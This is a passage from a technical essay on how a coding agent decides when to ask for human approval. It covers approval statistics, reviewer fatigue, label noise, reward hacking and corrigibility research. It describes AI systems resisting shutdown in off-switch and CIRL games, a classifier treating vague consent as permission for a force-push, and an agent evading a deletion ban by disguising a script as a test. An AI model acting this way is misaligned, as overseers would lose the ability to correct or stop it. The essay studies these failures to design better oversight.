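| | Ordinary tool calls blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the 17% miss rate is imprecise, and its exact 95% upper bound is about 28%.

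In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

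A trigger that counts approvals can fail in the same way when its classes are too broad. If force-pushes belong to the same class as ordinary pushes, 59 clean approvals of ordinary pushes will let the agent overwrite the shared history without asking. Asking about plans has a similar problem. Users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands, so one question about a plan could be worth more than 50 about its steps. But approval of a plan to tidy a project doesn't cover a deletion the plan never mentioned.

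Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The 13.6% figure measures how people handled one prompt among many, not how well an attentive expert can do.

### Approval without the facts

Even an attentive developer can't judge what the approval prompt leaves out. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

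Sometimes the fact missing from an approval prompt is something the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

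One study tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
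| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers with either prompt approved seven of 30 unsafe actions.

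An approval is better evidence that an action is safe when the person approving it knows more about the action. Volunteers were 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless action as an unsafe one when they saw the short description, and 3.6 times as likely when they saw the last prompt. An agent should therefore record what the developer saw when approving a command. After an uninformative prompt is improved, the agent should not rely on approvals from the old prompt to run commands without asking.

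Better prompts also take longer to read. If the penalty for asking a question, Q, is proportional to reading time, it is about twice as large for the last prompt as for the first. This lowers a threshold of 0.9 to about 0.8 under the formula τ = 1 − Q/E, so the agent should ask fewer but better questions. The gains may also be smaller in practice, because half of the requests in the experiment were violations, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare.

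### Escalated and approved anyway

A trigger can escalate the right actions without preventing them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

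One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The second group approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the first group. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten therefore didn't make people noticeably stricter, although the session may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

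A third group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. The main reason was that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", and people approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had explicitly approved 133.

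Some of these approvals may have been sincere. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. The 61% rate is harder to compare with the others because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts. If we count the 31 actions that "never" blocked as refusals, the third group still approved 58% of the overreach it decided on.

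The same action can have very different approval rates under different permission systems, so a bound computed from approvals under one system may not hold under another. For example, 35% of people approved the purchase of travel insurance when they decided on every action, and 61% did when their own "ask" rule sent it back to them. People reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, so a developer's satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether their approvals protect them.

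### When asking more catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens if each question makes the next answer less reliable. In its simulation, a language model scores 125 agent actions for risk, and the agent escalates those that score at or above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ questions is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 questions. Each further question then lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

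A dangerous action can get through because the agent never escalated it or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Escalating more often reduces the first failure but increases the second, since reviewing harmless actions leaves the reviewer less attention for a dangerous one later.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the agent escalates everything |
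|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the paper says a human study is still needed. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult and involved far more danger than a normal working day. The kappa of 0.52 in the first section comes from the same actions, and its three "reviewers" were language-model personas, not people. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45. This suggests that reasonable reviewers may disagree, but it doesn't measure how much real developers disagree.

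Anthropic's study supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking fewer questions might bring them back to that rate, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

Whether asking less is better depends on how well the agent ranks commands by risk. Suppose ten of 200 commands are dangerous, and a developer catches 17% of the dangerous commands that appear in the first 50 questions and 5% of those that appear later. If the agent asks about all 200 in random order, the developer catches 0.8 of the ten on average. If it asks only about the 50 it considers riskiest, and these include seven of the ten, the developer catches 1.2 on average. Asking less is worse if the riskiest 50 include fewer than five of the ten.

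Pessimistic rules are especially prone to this problem because they make the agent ask most when the record is short. At τ = 0.9, an agent with 20 classes of commands needs 580 clean approvals to clear them all with the exact bound, but only 160 with the mean. The extra requests push the developer further into the range where approvals are least informative, and the stricter rule then uses those approvals as evidence.

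The extra questions have some value. Suppose a class contains only commands that the developer would refuse after reading them properly. If the developer has a 17% chance of noticing the problem each time, the chance of 29 approvals in a row is 0.5%, compared with 23% for the eight that the mean requires. But if fatigue lowers the chance of noticing to 5%, the chance of 29 approvals in a row is also 23%, so asking a tired developer 29 times is no safer than asking a fresh one eight times. And if the developer misunderstands what the command does, they may approve it every time.

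A designer could therefore use the strict bound only for commands that can do serious damage, and the mean for minor, reversible ones. This would leave the developer more attention for important questions.

### When wrong approvals break conformal guarantees

Statisticians call wrong verdicts in a data set *label noise*. Conformal methods can tolerate a lot of it, depending on the direction of the errors. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, prove that a conformal set calibrated on noisy labels still contains the true label as often as promised if, for every value t,

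Pr(score of the noisy label ≤ t) ≤ Pr(score of the true label ≤ t).

A high score means the label is surprising, so the condition means errors make the calibration labels look more surprising overall. The cut-off then rises, the sets grow and the agent asks more often. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes a weaker version of the condition, in which the inequality only has to hold at the cut-off the method chooses.

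Random mistakes usually satisfy this condition. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated an image classifier using labels from one person, whose labels differed from the majority label of about 50 people on roughly 5% of images. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. In a test of conformal risk control, the limit on missed labels held even though 40% of the original image labels were wrong.

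The guarantee can fail when errors replace a rare label with the most common one. In simulations with ten classes and 5% of the labels wrong, these errors pushed coverage below the 90% target, while errors spread evenly over the other classes raised it to about 94%. Einbinder and colleagues give an example from medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. Careless approval has the same pattern, because dangerous commands are rare and "approve" is by far the most common verdict.

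Suppose a developer would refuse ten of 99 past commands after proper thought but carelessly approved eight of those ten. With a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows four unwanted commands among the 99. The record shows only two refusals, so the rule lets the agent run everything, and about 10% of its actions are unwanted. If the developer also refused some good commands by accident, the rule would become stricter, so the agent would ask more questions but be no less safe.

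If a designer knows that the noise changes the distribution of verdicts by at most ε in total variation distance, lowering the limit by about 2ε restores the guarantee. This becomes impractical even when ε is small. If 3% of commands are dangerous and the developer approves 86% of those, ε is 2.6%. A 5% limit would have to fall below zero, so the agent would have to ask about everything. Einbinder and colleagues also warn that the total variation distance is hard to estimate without true labels.

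The share of bad commands that the developer catches is easier to measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user notices them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the developer catches a share c of unwanted commands and never refuses a good one, the true rate of unwanted commands is the recorded refusal rate divided by c. If the developer caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, a certified limit of 5% on the refusal rate would correspond to a limit of about 37% on the true rate. To certify a true rate of at most 5%, the agent would need 440 approvals with no refusals instead of 59.

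Suppose the developer catches ten of 20 planted errors. The exact lower bound on c is 0.30, so about 200 clean approvals are enough for a 5% limit. Both bounds must hold, so the total probability of failure is up to 10%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and the developer is about as alert when answering them as when answering the questions in the record. Each planted error also uses some of the developer's attention.

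## When the approval model is confidently wrong

Careless approvals can make a bound converge to the wrong value. So can an approval model that doesn't account for what makes a command harmful, or a log that records the overseer's answers incorrectly. In all these cases, more data makes the agent more confident but doesn't make it safer.

### A bias that more data can't remove

For a given command, let p be the probability of approval that the agent's estimate approaches as its record grows. Let a be the probability that the command is truly acceptable, meaning that the developer would approve it with all the facts and enough time to think. The difference between them is the bias b:

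a = p − b.

If L is a valid lower bound on p, then a ≥ L − b. A command that clears the threshold τ is therefore acceptable with probability at least τ − b, rather than at least τ.

Suppose p is 0.95 and b is 0.15, so the true figure is 0.80.

| Past requests approved | Exact lower bound | Margin for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.784 | 0.166 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.898 | 0.052 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.937 | 0.013 |
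| 9,500 of 10,000 | 0.946 | 0.004 |

As with miscalibrated probabilities, the margin shrinks as the agent handles more requests, but the bias remains. So at τ = 0.9, the agent escalates after 100 requests but acts alone after 1,000.

A designer who knew b could require L ≥ τ + b instead. But L can't exceed 1, so this works only if b ≤ 1 − τ, which equals Q/E. The largest workable bias is ten percentage points if a wrong action is ten times as bad as a question, and one point if it is a hundred times as bad. If the bias is above the limit, no record of approvals can justify acting alone.

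Comparing the model's predictions with the developer's answers can reveal the part of b that comes from the model, but not the part that comes from the answers.

### How search finds the errors

A coding agent usually has several ways to do a task. If it picks the one with the highest predicted approval, it favours commands whose approval it overestimates. Suppose it needs to free disk space and can choose from two commands with long records and 20 that are rarely used. Each rarely used command has four past verdicts and a 70% chance of being acceptable. The chance that at least one of these 20 has four approvals out of four is 99.6%.

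| Command | Past requests approved | Exact lower bound | Truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely used command with a lucky record | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 70% |
| Clear the package cache | 95 of 100 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Empty a "temp" folder that holds customers' uploads | 990 of 1,000 | 0.98 | 40% |

An agent that compares raw approval rates picks the command whose high rate is due to luck over only four verdicts. Ranking by the lower bound corrects this error because it discounts rates based on so little evidence. But it then puts the "temp" folder first, because the developer approved a thousand prompts that showed only the folder's name. If that folder had not been an option, the agent would have made the best choice by using the bound.

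Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this selection effect for AI models that score other models' answers. A generator produces K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors have variance v and their extremes are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer is at most

b̄ + √(2v ln K),

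where b̄ is an error that applies equally to every answer to the same question. Suppose an approval model's errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Leaving b̄ aside, the limit is about 13 points for 32 candidates, 19 for a thousand and 26 for a million. Searching harder makes the problem worse, but slowly.

The common error b̄ doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it can push all of them above an agent's threshold τ.

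Averaging several scoring models reduces v only as far as their errors are independent. With J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. In the example with 32 candidates, four such models would lower the limit from 13 points to 11.

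### Pessimism in learning from a fixed record

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions and results. The agent can't test an action to find out whether it has overestimated the action's value, so researchers subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. A lower bound on approval is pessimistic in the same way.

Language models have a similar problem when they learn from human preferences. Developers train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or select among its answers. Pushing too hard for a high score produces answers that exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called *reward hacking*. In 2023, teams led by Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein tested ensembles of reward models as a defence. According to Afrin and Shihab, ensembles often helped, especially when their members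 already differed before being fine-tuned as reward models. However, answers could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

Newer work applies pessimism when selecting an answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, have a language model write up to 512 answers to a question and choose the one with the highest value of

reward − λ × unfamiliarity,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its error tends to be larger on answers unlike those it saw in training.

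They trained this second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the share of correct choices among 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
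| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. The penalty prevented most of that decline. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked almost as well on GSM8K, and better on the two harder sets. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so wrong that combining its score with the penalty gave only half the accuracy of using the penalty alone.

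The penalty has no failure probability δ, and it measures how familiar an answer is, not whether it is correct. In one example, it moved a long wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer ignored the required format. A coding agent with such a penalty would avoid strange commands, but a command involving the "temp" folder looks as familiar as any other on its list.

Larger versions of the second network reproduced the activations more accurately but selected answers slightly less well, because they could also reproduce the activations for unusual answers. A designer who judged the network only by how well it fitted its training data would therefore pick the wrong size.

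### Certain about the wrong models

An agent can also become overconfident by reasoning correctly about an incomplete set of possibilities. Suppose it considers only two models of the developer, one in which the developer approves 95% of package installs and one in which the developer approves 70%. In fact, the developer approves every install from the company's own registry and refuses every other. Of the last 100 installs, 95 came from the registry. If the agent started with equal belief in both models, it now favours the first by about 500 million to one. Its lower bound on approval is 0.95, and it will install the next package from an unknown website without asking.

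This is *misspecification*: no model that the agent considers matches the truth. The guarantees that Cohen and Hutter prove exclude this case by assumption.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show why certainty matters for deference. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off. Suppose a script is worth 1 if it works as the developer wants and −5 if it destroys data, and the agent is 90% sure that it works. Running it at once is worth

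0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

Proposing the script to a developer who always judges correctly is worth 0.9, because the developer would stop it if it were harmful. So the agent gains 0.5 by asking. If it were 99% sure, it would gain only 0.05, and if it were certain, it would gain nothing. This gain is the (1 − p) × E from the first section, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

Suppose the developer mistakenly stops one good script in ten. Asking is then worth 0.81 to the agent that is 90% sure, so it still asks. For the agent that is 99% sure, asking is worth 0.891 and acting is worth 0.94, so it acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous if the agent is wrong about how sure it should be.

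*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a simple programming error to show how dangerous a confidently wrong model can be. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows. A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's game, one action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and another is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. The system then chooses the risky action whatever the person tells it.

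The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per game. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so no instructions can make the expected result positive. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system rates stopping as a loss. It is certain about the sign, so the person's order gives it no reason to reconsider.

A coding agent could have the same fault if its log recorded refused force-pushes as approved and approved ones as refused. After 59 refusals in a row, the agent would compute a lower bound of 0.95 on the probability of approval and stop asking before it force-pushes.

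Other work finds more ways for deference to fail:

- *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational person if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, an agent that has seen a test result the developer hasn't may expect a mistaken refusal.
- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.
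- Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.
- *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game with 100 rounds. An agent whose first proposal meets an order to shut down would rather stay on and propose something else in the next round. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", restores its willingness to shut down.

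An agent that follows the rule from the first section obeys every answer it gets, without weighing up whether to obey a refusal. A misspecified approval model therefore does harm mainly by stopping the agent from asking.

### Deference after the agent has learned everything

If deference depends on uncertainty, it should weaken as the agent learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection with an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be right. The AI begins to pursue the first, then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. If the programmers know which is right, letting them take over may be better than pursuing a compromise between the two.

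Suppose a compromise would achieve 0.5 of what is possible under the true goal, and the programmers would achieve 0.7 if the AI shut down. Shutting down is the better of these two options. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, learn the true goal by observing people, and then pursue it. If that would achieve 0.9, the AI prefers it. Uncertainty about the goal therefore doesn't make the AI defer if it expects to resolve that uncertainty later.

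Uncertainty that the AI can never resolve doesn't help either. Once the AI has learned all it can, it maximises the average over the goals that still seem possible, as if that average were a fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only which colour humanity likes best.

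Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the AI's resistance is a mistake only if it ends up with the wrong goal. If the true goal is among those it considers and it learns from people correctly, it can do better than they can. On this view, fully updated deference is the same problem as misspecification. The discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* illustrates the connection with an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream and may treat your request for chocolate as a bias against admitting that.

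This reply seems right about where the fault lies, but doesn't remove it. Suggested repairs include more flexible models and a wider range of candidates. But nobody can compute with a set of candidates broad enough to be sure of including the truth, and an agent can't tell from its own set that the truth is missing. A more modest defence is that the agent may stay uncertain long enough for its deference to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises what that deference requires: calibrated uncertainty, a person whose interventions are informative, and no other source of the same information.

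If the coding agent calculates the value of each question, it will assign no value to random audits of commands it is sure about. The designer therefore has to impose the audits as a fixed rule.

### Checking whether the model fits

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that infers the person's preferences can do better than one that always obeys, if its model of those preferences is right. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

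This suggests that an approval model should include too many features rather than too few. Adding features widens the bounds in the second section, so the agent would ask more questions, but that is a safer error than ignoring the source of a package.

Milli and colleagues also test the robot during a trial period, when it obeys every order and checks whether the preferences it infers from a person's first order would lead it to choose the same action. If the robot has the right features, the two actions should almost always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

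A similar check would catch the coding agent's mistake about packages. If every install had the same chance of approval, the probability that five refusals among 100 installs would fall exactly on the five from outside the registry would be about 1 in 75 million. The overall approval rate matches the agent's model, so the designer has to compare approval rates across package sources, and the log has to record the source of each install.

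Carey describes a fault that this kind of check misses. A person always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the system's model treats the two as the same action. The system predicts every choice correctly and passes the check, then carries out the bad action every time. A coding agent could do this if its log recorded both "delete the local branch" and "delete the shared branch" as "delete branch". Checks of fit also miss errors in the approvals, because a model can fit careless approvals perfectly.

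### Asking several different models

Disagreement between approval models is a reason to escalate, but agreement is weaker evidence that a command is safe. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the models' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every model overrates a command by ten points, the scores are the same as if the command were ten points more acceptable and the models were right.

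*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how common shared errors can be. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

That is a strong argument against voting, but a weaker one against escalating when models disagree. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if a person had reviewed every question on which any model dissented, at most 1.6% of the questions could have gone unreviewed with a wrong answer. This would have required many more reviews. The result also may not carry over to approval models, which could all learn from the same developer's hurried answers.

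Combining scores more pessimistically helped little in another of Afrin and Shihab's tests. Five models scored up to 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement, selected a correct answer for about 11% of the problems, compared with 10% for the plain average. This difference could be due to chance, and the model that generated the answers was so weak that the test could detect only large effects. Using all five models improved on a single model by 2.8 percentage points on average.

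A designer needs evidence from outside the group of models to detect an error they share. Afrin and Shihab show that two noisy measures of quality can reveal the size of that error, as long as the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. For a coding agent, one measure could be whether a restored copy of the project still works, and the other could be a careful human review. The guarantee Afrin and Shihab computed from 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

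### Approval after longer thought

Careful human review can directly measure the part of b that comes from the approvals. Suppose a designer randomly picks 200 commands that the developer approved quickly, and the developer examines each one properly in a copy of the project and changes their mind about ten. The estimated bias is about 5%, with an exact 95% upper bound of 8.3%. To keep a threshold of 0.9 on true acceptability, the agent would need a lower bound on quick approval of about 0.983, which takes around 180 clean approvals instead of 29. There is up to a 10% chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong.

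At a threshold of 0.99, the bias would have to be below one percentage point, and showing that takes at least 299 careful reviews in which the overseer never changes their mind. It makes more sense to skip the quick approvals and carefully review every command with this threshold.

Giving the overseer more time to think helps with haste and missing facts, but not with a misunderstanding that remains afterward. A developer who doesn't know that another team stores its backups in a folder may still approve deleting the folder after an hour of study. The bias may also be much larger on the commands the agent selects than on average, because the agent's search concentrates errors among its top choices. The designer should therefore review those choices as well as a random sample.

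An agent that chooses among thousands of long plans by predicted approval may also pick one whose description would persuade the overseer but whose effects are bad. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests asking people to judge only short or simple proposals, which they can evaluate more accurately. But the number of questions then grows with the length of the task, and a person who approves each step may still miss the steps' combined effect.

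### Rules that no prediction can override

A fixed rule, such as Taneja and Weber's severe classes, doesn't depend on the approval model. If force-pushes are in a severe class, the agent asks regardless of its bound, so swapped labels in the log do no harm.

In the game with the sign error, Carey tests a hard-coded rule that makes the system shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person can then order the safe action, followed by shutdown. This yields 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Without the rule, no instructions could achieve a positive result.

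But the gain disappears if the faulty system can avoid reaching the point where the person can shut it down. Carey's first repair, a large reward for shutting down, makes the system shut down even when it works properly, so the system achieves nothing. The second, compensating the system for whatever it would lose by shutting down, works if avoiding that point leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

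A coding agent that isn't allowed to delete files could get around the rule by writing a script that deletes them and calling it a test. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the rule, because a search for commands it can run without asking will tend to find the ones the rule misses. The rule should therefore apply to effects rather than to the text of commands, for example by denying the agent's account permission to delete the files.

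In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi builds such priorities into the agent's objective. The agent ranks five aims in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher aim. The off switch counts as usable only if the agent would end up off after waiting for an order and being told to stop. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round of the game with partial observation, where an ordinary agent may bypass even a rational person.

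A proof of this kind still holds only if the agent represents the higher aims correctly. Carey instead recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the agent's goals, beliefs and list of actions contain errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module. For a coding agent, the module could run outside the agent's machine and hold the only credentials for production servers and backups. It would release them for one command at a time, after the developer approves that command.

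This covers only the harms the designer thought to include. It also can't improve the developer's answer, so a hurried "yes" would still release the credentials.
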